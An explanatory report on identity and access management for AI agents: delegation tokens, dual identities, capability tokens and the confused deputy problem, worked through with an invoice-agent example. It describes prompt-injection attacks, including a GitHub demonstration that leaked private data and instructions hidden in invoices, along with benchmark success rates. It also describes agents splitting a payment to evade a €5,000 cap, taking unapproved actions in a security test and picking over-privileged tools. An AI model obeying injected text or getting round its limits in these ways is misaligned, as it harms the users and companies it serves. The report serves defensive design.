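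A record of the chain doesn't guarantee that each agent has less authority than the one that delegated to it, either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the standard fields don't include a reduction in authority that the infrastructure computes and enforces at each step. The company's server configuration determines whether the search agent gets a smaller scope than the invoice agent.

Existing rules also don't ensure that two companies' systems will handle a chain of delegation the same way. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft, proposes rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain. It offers six versions of these rules, partly because companies may not want to show every participant the full chain. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well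 but doesn't cover longer chains.

Limits shared by several agents are a separate problem. Suppose the invoice agent gives two sub-agents the right to prepare the single payment for invoice 1188. Each has a narrowed token and prepares a payment of €2,750. Neither has exceeded its authority, but the supplier may be paid twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrowing can't prevent this because two tokens can be identical while only one of their holders may use the remaining amount. Some component has to keep a running record of what has been used. Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent check the limit and reserve the payment in a single indivisible step before making it.

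### Withdrawing authority from the whole chain

If Dana cancels the task on Wednesday, the search and reading agents should lose their access too. *xChk* (2026) describes a system that does this by recording each agent's parent. When someone deletes an agent, the system revokes the keys of all its descendants. If the person at the top of the chain loses authority, the whole chain becomes invalid, and the agents can't restore it by issuing each other new credentials.

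The rule needs more care when people share an agent. Suppose Dana and Milo use the same search agent. If Dana cancels, the agent should stop working for Dana but continue working for Milo. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that handles this by revoking individual links in the chain. An agent keeps access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid.

Under RFC 8693, a token exchange is a one-time event, so revoking the original token doesn't automatically affect tokens that the server issued from it. South's paper calls revocation "largely unsolved", especially for tokens that agents have narrowed without contacting a server. A service can check each link in the delegation chain against a current revocation list, as AGENTCAP requires, but having to obtain that list removes part of the advantage of working offline.

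South suggests two partial remedies. One is the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol that lets an identity provider notify other services in near real time that someone has withdrawn access. The other is to limit how many operations a token allows. A fast agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, but a token for two payments permits only two, no matter how late the revocation arrives.

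Revocation also can't undo what an agent has already done. If the payment system has accepted a request, cancelling the agent's token doesn't cancel the payment. Zhou and Zhang add that if the connection failed before a reply arrived, the company may not know whether the payment went through. The company has to check with the payment system before it lets another agent try again.

### The case for delegation

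South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. Registering the agent as a device establishes only the first, and the service can't verify any of the three if the agent logs in with a person's password.

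One proposal uses separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation. Ordinary login systems already issue the user's token. The agent's token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets the scope and expiry of the delegation.

A service might want this information even if nobody is attacking it. In one of their examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it everything the physician could see, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the delegation token had described the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

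Delegation also fits the way authority already works in a company. Dana's employer decided what Dana may do, and Dana can pass on part of that authority without asking an administrator to design a new role. The company can limit an outside vendor's agent in the same way, even if it can't inspect the vendor's servers. When something goes wrong, the company can see from the log whose authority the agent was using, although the log doesn't determine who is liable.

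Much of this is practical today. South and colleagues conclude that existing OAuth systems work well when an agent uses tools inside one organisation and the user is present. They compare the consent step to letting a calendar application read your appointments, which many people have already done.

### People have more rights than a task needs

The intersection rule confines an agent to its task only if the task grant is narrow. If the consent screen offers Dana a single choice, such as "access the payment system on your behalf", M is as large as D within that system. Only the agent's ceiling and the company's rules then restrict the agent further, and they work much like the fixed privileges of the device model. A private person who connects an agent to a personal mailbox may have neither restriction.

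OAuth scopes encourage broad grants. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "files.read", which doesn't specify a purpose, which documents are relevant or how many times it can be used. The access also doesn't end with the task, so if the agent finishes both invoices on Monday, it may still have access until Friday.

South and colleagues reply that users should restrict resources first. Files, databases and websites are easy to list, and ordinary software can enforce the list even if someone tricks the model. They concede that such lists can become long and that each system needs its own. This approach works well for Dana's agent, because every invoice and supplier already has a number, but less well for a personal assistant that might need any message from the past ten years to answer a question.

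### Vague instructions

Dana is unlikely to write out a task grant, and is more likely to tell the agent to "deal with this week's invoices". That instruction leaves unclear whether the agent may write to suppliers. If the agent decides, it is setting the limits of its own authority.

South and colleagues agree that plain language is too unreliable to be the only control. They propose having a language model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the user then reviews. In their example, a user allows an agent to work in a project's directories but not in the financial folders. The model lists the permitted and prohibited directories, the user corrects and approves the list, and ordinary software then enforces it.

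This is an improvement because a mistake in the list is visible before the agent starts work. But Dana now has to notice during the review that a rule is too broad, and people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading them. South and colleagues also leave open how reliably models translate the instructions. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker who can influence the prompt may get the model to propose a broader grant than the user intended.

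The translation should therefore start from the smallest plausible grant. If the model leaves out permission to email suppliers, the agent stops and Dana loses some time. If it allows email to any address, the agent could leak data without Dana ever finding out.

### One agent and many people

The delegate model handles several users well if each request belongs to one of them. The agent gets one token for Dana's task and another for Milo's, and the payment system applies different limits to each. Problems begin when the agent's output reaches people other than the delegator.

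South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can. When someone in the channel asks a question, the agent discloses a salary to everyone there. Every access check succeeds, because the checks cover what the officer may read, not who will see the answer.

For a shared answer, the relevant limit is the overlap between the readers' rights. If U is the set of people who will see the answer, the agent may use a document x only if

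x ∈ Read(u) for every u in U,

where Read(u) is everything that person u may read. Membership can change after the agent has posted its answer, so someone who joins later may see information that was never meant for them.

Memory can cause a similar leak even without a shared channel. The agent might read a confidential supplier contract for Dana and later use its contents to answer Milo. Separate credentials don't prevent this if both tasks share a memory. The company would need to keep a separate memory for each user, or attach the original access limits to everything the agent stores.

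According to South, no widely used protocol supports agents that serve a team in this way. Access systems that compare detailed attributes of users and documents can enforce the overlap, but they are complex to set up.

### Work that continues without the user

Some tasks last longer than the user's session. South describes an agent that prepares for a new employee's arrival over several days or weeks by ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. A token that stops working when a manager logs out can't support this task.

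Lampson and colleagues met the same problem in 1992 with programs that kept running after the user had left. They suggested a highly available service that would renew the program's credentials until the user told it to stop, but they had not worked out the details. OAuth's refresh tokens are comparable, since they let software obtain new access tokens. RFC 8693 allows servers to issue refresh tokens when the user will be absent.

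Long-lasting access brings back some of the dangers of a stored password. An attacker who steals the refresh token may be able to use it for weeks. Dana's rights may also change during that time. If Dana moves to another department on Wednesday, the agent should lose Dana's payment rights that day. That happens only if the server checks Dana's current rights at every renewal and issues short-lived access tokens.

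South proposes giving the agent a lasting identity, separate from the user's session, so that it can authenticate on its own while still acting under delegated authority. If it needs to do something outside that authority, such as offer a signing bonus above the normal limit, it can send a request to the right manager's phone and continue with other work while it waits.

Treating an agent as a person's delegate works when the task has a clear delegator who is away. It fits less well when an agent processes every invoice that arrives overnight, whether or not a clerk has asked for it. Naming one employee as the delegator would make the company's routine work depend on that employee's job. The company can instead make itself the delegator and give the agent a grant for the nightly run. It still has to assign an employee to renew that grant and cancel it when the work ends.

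## Giving the agent its own identity as well as delegated rights

The invoice agent processes newly arrived invoices each night, and during the day Dana or Milo may ask it to deal with a particular one. Under the dual model, it uses its own baseline rights for the nightly run and delegated rights for a clerk's task. It appears in the log under the same identity in both cases.

### Own rights and on-behalf-of rights

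*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, describes this model in detail. The coalition is an industry project, and the paper's contributors include staff of Google, IBM, Amazon and Meta. In this model, an agent has its "own rights", which belong to its identity, and "on-behalf-of" rights, which it exercises for a person or another system. Its own rights must be distinct from those of any user, and each delegation must stay visible in credentials and logs.

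The paper works through an invoice agent much like Dana's. It reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders, proposes payments and makes small ones automatically:

1. When the company deploys the agent, the platform registers it and issues an identity with attributes such as its version and risk tier.
2. The agent receives short-lived credentials for three services. It may read invoices, read purchase orders and make payments within strict limits.
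3. When a clerk logs in and starts a session, the agent also receives a token that names both the clerk and the agent. The token might allow it to view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres.
4. During the session, the agent identifies itself to each service with its own credentials and presents the clerk's token alongside them. The service checks both.

One of the paper's sample rules allows a payment only if the requester is the invoice agent, the person behind the request is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The rule would block an agent working alone at night, because no analyst is behind the request. The company would need a second, presumably stricter, rule for the nightly run.

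Keeping the two sets of rights apart lets the company restrict one without the other when something looks wrong. If payments to a new supplier suddenly rise, security staff can stop the automatic payments and still let clerks use the agent, or they can limit what clerks may delegate without affecting the nightly run.

The baseline rights are different from the agent's ceiling, which is the most it may do for anybody. Let B be the baseline rights. When the agent works alone, its authority is

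G = B ∩ P,

where P is what the company's rules permit. When it works for a clerk, the intersection rule of the delegate model applies, with the ceiling C in it. A company could set C equal to B, but then the agent could never do anything for Dana that it can't do alone. Dana's company may want the agent to write to suppliers only when a clerk has asked it to. In that case the right to send mail belongs in C and not in B.

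The coalition also wants companies to eliminate "standing privilege", meaning broad access that exists whether or not a task needs it. This is in some tension with its other advice, because baseline rights that the agent can use every night come close to standing privilege. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one works, but the agent can still get a new one whenever it runs. A practical solution is to keep the set of baseline rights, B, small.

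### Agents as "first-class" entities

NIST took much the same position in its August post, which calls for treating agents as "first-class entities". The term means that a company's directory has entries for agents, as it has for employees and services, and implies nothing about legal status. NIST ties each agent to the user or system that operates it, so the nightly run, which has no user, can be tied to a system.

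NIST's main reason for giving agents their own identity is accountability. If people and agents share credentials, a company can lose non-repudiation, which is the ability to prove who made a transaction so that they can't later deny it. Payments and health records especially depend on this. The same problem can arise without a shared password. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's local account impersonates the employee and can reach whatever that account can reach.

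NIST is less confident about agents used by consumers. A bank, for example, has little control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. NIST deferred the principles for durable agent systems to Booth's October post.

A 2026 position paper goes further into what is wrong with the alternatives. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, considers four ways in which companies identify agents today:

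| How the company identifies the agent | What is missing |
|---|---|
| By the user's own session | The log can't separate the agent from the user, and the agent gets all the user's permissions |
| By a service account with a fixed secret | The account has no designated owner and no expiry |
| By a workload identity | It shows which service is calling, but not for whom or with what consent |
| Not at all, as with many browser plugins | The company can't list, govern or revoke the agent |

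Kalyanasundaram concludes that an agent needs four things: a traceable identity with a responsible owner, permissions that can be narrower than the user's, a lifecycle that doesn't disrupt its users, and tokens that identify both the person and the agent. The access rules must also distinguish between an agent acting alone and an agent acting for someone. OAuth already has a procedure for each case. The "client credentials" procedure gives software a token for itself, while the "authorization code" procedure requires a user's consent first.

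Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, which sells identity software, and the paper argues for a design without testing it. Its list is still useful because it shows that two seemingly opposed positions differ little. Kalyanasundaram calls agents principals, whereas the AIMS draft (the proposal that applies workload identity to AI agents) calls them workloads. But Kalyanasundaram accepts that workload identity is a natural foundation and that a token naming the user fills the gap in the table. AIMS also allows for such a token. In both designs, the agent has its own identity and sometimes acts with a person's authority.

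### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing logins and access in organisations. Its extension for AI agents, Entra Agent ID, was generally available by May 2026, as the title of Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* indicates. Microsoft divides an agent's identity into three required objects and an optional fourth:

- The blueprint is a template for one or more agents. It holds the credentials, and any policy set on it covers every agent created from it.
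- The blueprint principal records that the blueprint is present in a particular customer's directory. It is the object that obtains tokens and appears in the logs.
- The agent identity is what a specific agent uses to reach other systems. It has permissions but no credentials, so the blueprint has to obtain its tokens.
- The agent's user account, which is optional, gives the agent things that normally belong to an employee, such as a mailbox and a calendar.

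For the invoice agent, Dana's company would need one blueprint and one agent identity. If the same team built a second agent for supplier disputes on the same platform, both agents could share the blueprint. The blueprint would have only the permissions that both agents need, and each agent identity would add its own. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints for agents that run on different platforms or belong to different teams, so that an attacker who compromises one group doesn't reach the others.

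Security staff often speak of "attended" and "unattended" software, depending on whether a user is present. Microsoft's terms are "interactive" (or "assistive") and "autonomous":

| | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | on demand, for a signed-in user | in the background, without a user |
| Whose rights it uses | the user's, as far as the user has delegated them | its own |
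| Who grants the rights | the user or an administrator consents | administrators |
| Whom the token is about | the user | the agent |

An interactive agent can't open a login page and start a session by itself. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the blueprint must first receive a user's token from another application. For example, Dana would log in to a chat program, which would pass Dana's token to the blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes a shorter path for an autonomous agent, in which the blueprint obtains a token with the agent as both actor and subject, and no user is involved.

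The user account covers a third case, which Microsoft calls a "digital worker". Microsoft's example is an AI sales representative with a real mailbox, an entry in the company's address list and a human manager. The account is paired with the agent identity and doesn't replace it. Microsoft advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee account because login policies designed for people don't apply correctly to agents, and because routine reviews of staff accounts can remove an agent's access by mistake.

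There is less agreement about how many identities a company needs. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one for each running instance of an agent. Microsoft advises against that when a company runs several copies of the same agent to handle more work, because it says the extra directory entries wouldn't help with audit or access control. The claim about audit seems too strong, because a shared identity doesn't show which of ten copies a malicious invoice has taken over. To find out, the company would need a session number in each log entry, as Microsoft suggests for agents that exist in very large numbers.

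Scale also limits this approach. Microsoft presents agent identities as suitable for agents that a workflow might create and destroy thousands of times a day, but its design guide calls one identity per meeting or document impractical at high volume "with directory-level identities today". An orchestrating agent can create a temporary identity for a single job and delete it afterwards, but this adds an unpredictable delay.

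### How common separate identities are

Separate identities still seem to be the exception. Otsuka and colleagues report the most direct figure, 21.9%, and the accounts of borrowed and shared credentials from NIST and Carleton are consistent with it.

Vendor surveys need more caution. Kalyanasundaram cites a report that found 144 non-human identities for every human one. The report comes from Entro Labs, part of a company that sells security for non-human identities. Its figure includes service accounts and API keys as well as agents, so it shows that companies have many software credentials to manage but doesn't measure how many agents have their own identity.

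Defaults may give agents their own identities faster than guidance does, because nobody has to choose to set them up. According to Microsoft, when someone builds an agent in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for making agents with little code, the agent automatically gets an Entra identity and its creator becomes its sponsor.

Large organisations also have to make identities work across departments. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies in August, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa. Identifying agents came up repeatedly in at least three groups at the IETF's November meeting. Afterwards, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent* why anyone wants to identify agents, and what this means for the people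 they act for. Inside Dana's company, a token that names both agent and user reveals little, since the employer already knows what its clerks do at work. Sending it to outside services is more of a concern, because each of them learns who is behind the request.

### The confused deputy

The main objection to the dual model is that an agent with two sets of rights may use the wrong one. Computer scientists know this as the confused deputy problem, after a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

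1. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they let the compiler write to files in SYSX, no matter who was running it.
3. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file.
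5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, and opened it.
6. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked this correctly. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

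The compiler's programmers could have fixed this case by making it reject any output file in SYSX. But they would have had to add a similar check for every other place that the compiler could write to and its users couldn't, and update the checks as the system changed.

AI agents have the same weakness, and a stranger can exploit it without running the program. Kalyanasundaram recounts a May 2025 demonstration involving GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Researchers posted a malicious message on a public project, where it was read by an AI assistant connected to a user's GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools. The assistant followed the instructions in the message and leaked data from the user's private projects, which it could read but the person who posted the message could not.

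### What happens when the agent pools its rights

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent baseline rights for the nightly run, and Dana and Milo each ask it to deal with invoice 1189, which is for €4,600. Dana has also allowed it to write to the supplier.

| Operation | Agent's own rights (B) | Delegated by Milo (G_M) | Delegated by Dana (G_D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare payments | up to €5,000 | up to €1,000 | up to €4,600, for invoice 1189 |
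| Read supplier records | all | the supplier of invoice 1189 | the supplier of invoice 1189 |
| Send mail | none | none | to the supplier of invoice 1189 |

If the payment system accepts any request that either set allows, the agent's authority is the union of the two. Let r be the request to prepare a payment of €4,600. When the agent works for Milo,

r ∉ G_M, but r ∈ B ∪ G_M.

The payment goes through on the agent's own authority, as it did when the company had registered the agent with fixed privileges.

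This can be harmful even though the agent could have prepared the same payment that night. Suppose two open orders are for €4,600 and the invoice could belong to either. On the nightly run, the agent would stop and report this. If Milo instead tells it to use the second order, the payment depends on Milo's judgement, which the company doesn't yet trust above €1,000.

Pooling can also make possible something that neither set allows. Imagine that invoice 1189 contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier a list of all the other suppliers' bank details. This plan, π, needs two permissions: to read every supplier record and to send mail to this supplier. With A(π) for the permissions that the plan needs,

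A(π) ⊄ B, A(π) ⊄ G_D, but A(π) ⊆ B ∪ G_D.

The agent can leak the whole register if it has both its own rights and Dana's, because its own let it read all the records and Dana's let it send mail. With only its own rights, it couldn't send the mail, and with only Dana's, it would have just one supplier's details to send.

Making the agent state which set of rights it is using for each request would solve Hardy's problem, but not this one. The agent could read the records under its own rights and then send the mail under Dana's, and each request would pass. The company has to confine the whole task to one set of rights and keep what the agent learned on the nightly run out of Dana's session. Microsoft recommends a shared memory store for this kind of system, with the data filtered by session when the agent retrieves it. Entra checks only whether the agent may use the store, so the separation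 depends on the filter in the company's own software.

The Coalition for Secure AI prevents the agent from combining its own rights with the user's by requiring services to check both when the agent acts for someone. It wants this check at every step, including the last one before the data or the payment. This works as long as the request indicates that the agent is acting for someone. If the program around the model attaches only the agent's own token to Milo's request, the request looks like a normal one from the nightly run, and the payment system cannot detect that Milo is involved.

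The model therefore shouldn't choose which token to use. The program can choose at the start of a task and withhold the agent's own token while a clerk is giving instructions. A simpler solution is to register two agents with the same code, one for the nightly run and one for the clerks. The company then has the minor inconvenience of maintaining two entries, but neither agent holds both sets of rights. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement as its simplest pattern, in which a single agent either always acts for a signed-in user or always acts as itself.

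### Letting permission travel with the request

Hardy's own answer, in an article subtitled "or why capabilities might have been invented", was to use capabilities. A capability carries its own permission, so the guard doesn't need to look up who is asking. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had introduced the term in 1966, two decades before Hardy's article.

With capabilities, the Tymshare user would have given the compiler the right to write to a particular output file, instead of just the file's name. The compiler would have used that capability to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it couldn't have made the compiler write debugging output there.

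The same approach works for Milo. The request to pay invoice 1189 arrives with a capability token that reflects Milo's rights, and the program attaches this token to the payment request. The payment system checks Milo's limit of €1,000, not the agent's own limit of €5,000, and rejects the payment.

Some OAuth tokens already come close to this. Dana's on-behalf-of token for invoice 1188, for example, carries a specific permission with the request. The main difference is how the service uses the token. A strict capability-based service decides from the token alone, while many OAuth services also look up the user or the agent in their own tables, where they may find broader rights.

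Programs that use capabilities still have to be designed carefully. The compiler's programmers would have specified in code which capability to use for each output. But if a language model can choose from several tokens, a hidden instruction can get it to choose the most powerful one, so the nightly run's token still has to be kept out of the clerk's session.

### How macaroons work

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) explained in *Macaroons* how the holder of a capability token can narrow the access it grants. Their method uses a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

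Suppose the payment system has a secret key k and issues a token for preparing payments. In simplified form, it calculates

s₀ = H(k, "prepare payments").

Each restriction, which the inventors call a caveat, then produces a new code, with the previous code as its key:

s₁ = H(s₀, "invoice 1189 only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "at most €4,600")

s₃ = H(s₂, "before Friday 17:00").

The payment system could add the first two caveats before it gives the token to the invoice agent. The agent then adds the third without contacting the payment system, and passes the token to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives the four texts and s₃, but none of the earlier codes.

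When the sub-agent uses the token, the payment system repeats the calculation, starting from k. If the result matches s₃, nobody has altered the texts. The system then checks that the request meets every caveat. The sub-agent can use s₃ to add a fourth caveat, but it can't remove the deadline, because that would require s₂, which it doesn't have.

Checking a macaroon requires k, and anyone who has k can create new tokens without limits. Macaroons are therefore best suited to a service that checks its own tokens. Biscuits, a later format, use public-key signatures instead, so other services can check a token without being able to create one.

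A basic macaroon also works for anyone who copies it. NIST recommends making the sender of an ordinary OAuth token prove possession of a separate key, and the same remedy applies here. A capability token doesn't have to name anyone, so the payment system could accept a valid token without identifying the agent that used it. That is a good reason to combine the two approaches, with the capability token determining what the agent may do and the log recording the agent's own identity.

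### Capability tokens in recent agent systems

Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that apply these ideas to AI agents. CAPMAS uses macaroons for multi-agent systems. It selects a scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions, and the agents can then only narrow that scope. AIP uses signed credentials to tie authority to specific calls.

SUDP keeps the credentials away from the agent. The user approves a single operation, described in a standard format. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. If Dana approved a payment of €2,750 for invoice 1188, an attacker with full control of the agent could not use that approval to pay another invoice.

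It is hard to say how this compares with ordinary OAuth delegation in daily use. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, has asked NIST to include both approaches in its planned demonstration and compare their security, scalability and running costs. The comparison would be useful, though SpruceID has a commercial interest in the result.

Macaroons and similar formats don't solve the problem of vague instructions, because somebody still has to choose the first scope. In CAPMAS and some other systems, that choice depends partly on a language model or a similar measure of meaning. If the first scope is too broad, every later token can narrow it correctly and still allow too much. An administrator can write the scopes by hand for routine work such as matching invoices, but not for every question a clerk might ask.

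Misuse within the token's scope is even harder to prevent. Dana allows the agent to email the supplier of invoice 1189 to ask for the order number. The token permits any email to this supplier, because the mail server can check a message's address but not its purpose. A hidden instruction in the invoice could make the agent tell the supplier how much Dana is authorised to pay. The mail server would send that message because the token is valid and the recipient is correct.

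Zhou and Zhang give a general condition for avoiding such gaps. Let P be the policy that the user approved, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) everything that those checks allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the terms of the policy, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The implementation preserves the policy if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

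The message about Dana's limit is in the set on the left, because the mail server allows it, but not in the set on the right, because Dana approved only a question about an order number.

They propose "effect contracts" as one way to close the gap. Each tool would come with a description of what it may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A guard could then check these effects against the policy before allowing a call. The guard will miss any effect the contract leaves out, and it will block legitimate work if the contract lists effects the tool doesn't have. Someone also has to update the contract whenever the tool changes. For Dana's email, a contract could establish that the tool sends free text to an outside address. The company could then require a fixed template for the question about the order number. A dispute with a supplier needs free text, however, so the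 guard would have to judge what the message means.

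## What each model assumes about the agent's goals

A guard that can't judge what a message means has to rely on an assumption about why the agent is sending it. The device, delegate and dual models each include such an assumption, mostly unstated. Here, an agent's "goal" is the result its steps lead towards, whether or not the software wants anything.

Let G be the permissions in force, as before, and let V be the set of requests that would serve the delegator. A guard can test whether a request r is in G but not whether it is in V, because membership in V depends on facts such as what Dana meant and whether the goods arrived.

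The device model assumes a fixed function that the company knows in advance. If that holds, the agent's fixed rights, J, are close to V, and any attempt to step outside J signals a fault or an intrusion. RFC 8520 profiles for scanners and similar devices rest on this reasoning. The delegate model assumes that the agent pursues the delegator's aim. Harm then comes from the agent misunderstanding Dana's wishes or doing more than the task needs. The dual model assumes neither, since it gives the agent rights of its own. But a right to prepare payments doesn't specify what the payments should be for, so the company still needs a rule for proper use, such as "only for goods that have arrived".

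When applied to agents, the device model raises false alarms and misses real intrusions. An agent that tries to write to a supplier about a missing order number sets off the alarm because it has left its profile, even though there is no fault or intrusion. If hidden text in an invoice leads an agent to prepare a payment, that is an intrusion, but the alarm doesn't go off because preparing the payment is within the agent's profile.

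### A misread instruction

Suppose Dana types "Prepare 1188, less the €250 credit note". If the agent misreads the number and prepares a payment for invoice 1198, from another supplier, a task grant limited to invoice 1188 blocks the request. Fixed privileges would allow it because they cover every invoice up to €5,000. The agent's own rights under the dual model would also allow it, which is another reason to withhold them while the agent works for Dana.

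If the agent finds the right invoice but overlooks the credit note, it prepares a payment of €2,750 instead of €2,500. That amount is within the agent's limit, Dana's limit, the order and a task grant for the full invoice, so only a grant for €2,500 would stop the payment. If the language model that misread Dana also drafted the grant, the grant would contain the same mistake. Dana has to see the figure before the agent starts, or the person who releases the payment has to know about the credit note.

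The delegate model suits this case best because, apart from the mistake, the agent's steps lead towards what Dana asked for. Nobody designed the mistake to get past a reviewer, so checking a random sample of payments will give the company a fair idea of how often such errors happen.

### Text planted in an invoice

Kim and colleagues call a prompt injection indirect when the attacker plants the instructions in material that the agent will later retrieve, such as a web page or document. Dana's agent regularly reads documents from outsiders, and a supplier could hide an instruction in one of them as white text on a white background. If the agent follows it, the agent keeps the same identity and token, and Dana's name still appears in the log. But the delegate model's assumption is now false, because the agent is working towards the attacker's aim.

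Whether a permission check helps depends on what the hidden text asks for:

| Hidden text asks the agent to | Fixed privileges | Task grant from Dana | Own rights, nightly run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the supplier register to a stranger | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Prepare €2,950 for invoice 1188 | allowed | blocked, because the limit is €2,750 | allowed |
| Match invoice 1189 to the second of two open orders for €4,600 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

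Rule R1 caps a payment at the value of its order, so it allows the €2,950 payment if the order was for €3,000 and the supplier has delivered only part of it. In the last row, the second order is for goods that haven't arrived. The agent should have stopped and told Dana about the two orders, but the payment is within its authority in every respect.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes a proposal that no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally all at once. Dana's agent largely meets this condition because it isn't allowed to send mail. This protects the supplier register but has no effect on the amount of a payment.

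Many tests of prompt injection use crude attacks that have nothing to do with the user's task. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these with subtler attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of simulated jobs in which agents use tools for banking, shopping and similar work. At each point where an agent would read outside text, they had a language model devise a wrong or harmful version of the correct next step and write an instruction to carry out that version. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0, and the injected instruction is to make it 51.0. A typical crude attack on the same task is an instruction to change the user's password.

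Seven models faced three attempts at each point. An attack succeeded if at least one attempt produced the intended result and the agent hadn't done the same thing without an attack. These are the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models:

| Aim of the injected text | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to the task | 1.5–5.9% | 0–6.3% |
| A wrong version of the task | 7.5–32.4% | 16.5–43.4% |
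| A harmful version of the task | 2.8–12.8% | 4.0–21.1% |

On AgentDojo, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 2.3% for unrelated attacks to 32.4% for wrong versions of the task. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 1.6% to 21.5%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because an unrelated attack had to change the state of the simulated system, while a subtle one usually only had to produce a particular tool call. The agents also ran without added defences. Even so, resistance to crude attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist a small change to an amount.

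This is a problem for the device model. Fixed privileges are good at stopping actions unrelated to the job, but the tested models already mostly resist those actions. Fixed privileges are much worse at stopping an agent from doing a slightly wrong version of the job.

How precisely the user words a request also seems to affect whether attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the agent, grouped banking tasks by how much the user left open. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, with no defence in place, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of the most open tasks, 23.2% of the middle group and 13.9% of the fully specified ones. A precise instruction may therefore help Dana both by supporting a narrower task grant and by leaving less room for hidden text to pass as part of the task.

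A detector that looks for suspicious text is another possible defence, but it can reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completes. In *AutoDojo*, a detector called PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, though adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

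### A route nobody intended

An agent can also cause trouble when it understands Dana correctly and nobody is attacking it. Suppose Dana asks it to prepare all of this week's invoices for release by Friday. Invoice 1190 is for €7,400, and rule R3 bars AI agents from preparing a payment above €5,000. The agent instead prepares two payments of €3,700 each.

The invoice is now ready, as Dana asked, but the agent has defeated the purpose of R3. Each payment passes R3 because it is below €5,000, and R1 because it is below the value of the order. Fixed privileges and the agent's own rights each allow both payments. A task grant for one payment per invoice blocks the second, but a looser grant for "this week's invoices" allows it.

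The company can close this route by making the payment system add up all the payments for an invoice before applying R3. Zhou and Zhang describe more general tools for checks across several calls, such as VIGIL, which examines the order of events and the values passed between calls. But someone has to write each rule, so the rules cover the routes people have foreseen.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which agents pursued their assigned goal through actions nobody had approved in 10 of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off.

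### More privilege than the task needs

Sometimes the unintended route is a more powerful tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simulated tasks to measure how often agents choose such tools. Each task comes with six tools, any of which could complete it alone. Three have ordinary privileges, and three have broader privileges or bypass safeguards. The ordinary tools can return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

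Six of the eleven models made such a choice in more than 30% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Errors made these choices much more common. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, compared with 13 after trying one ordinary tool and 35 after trying two.

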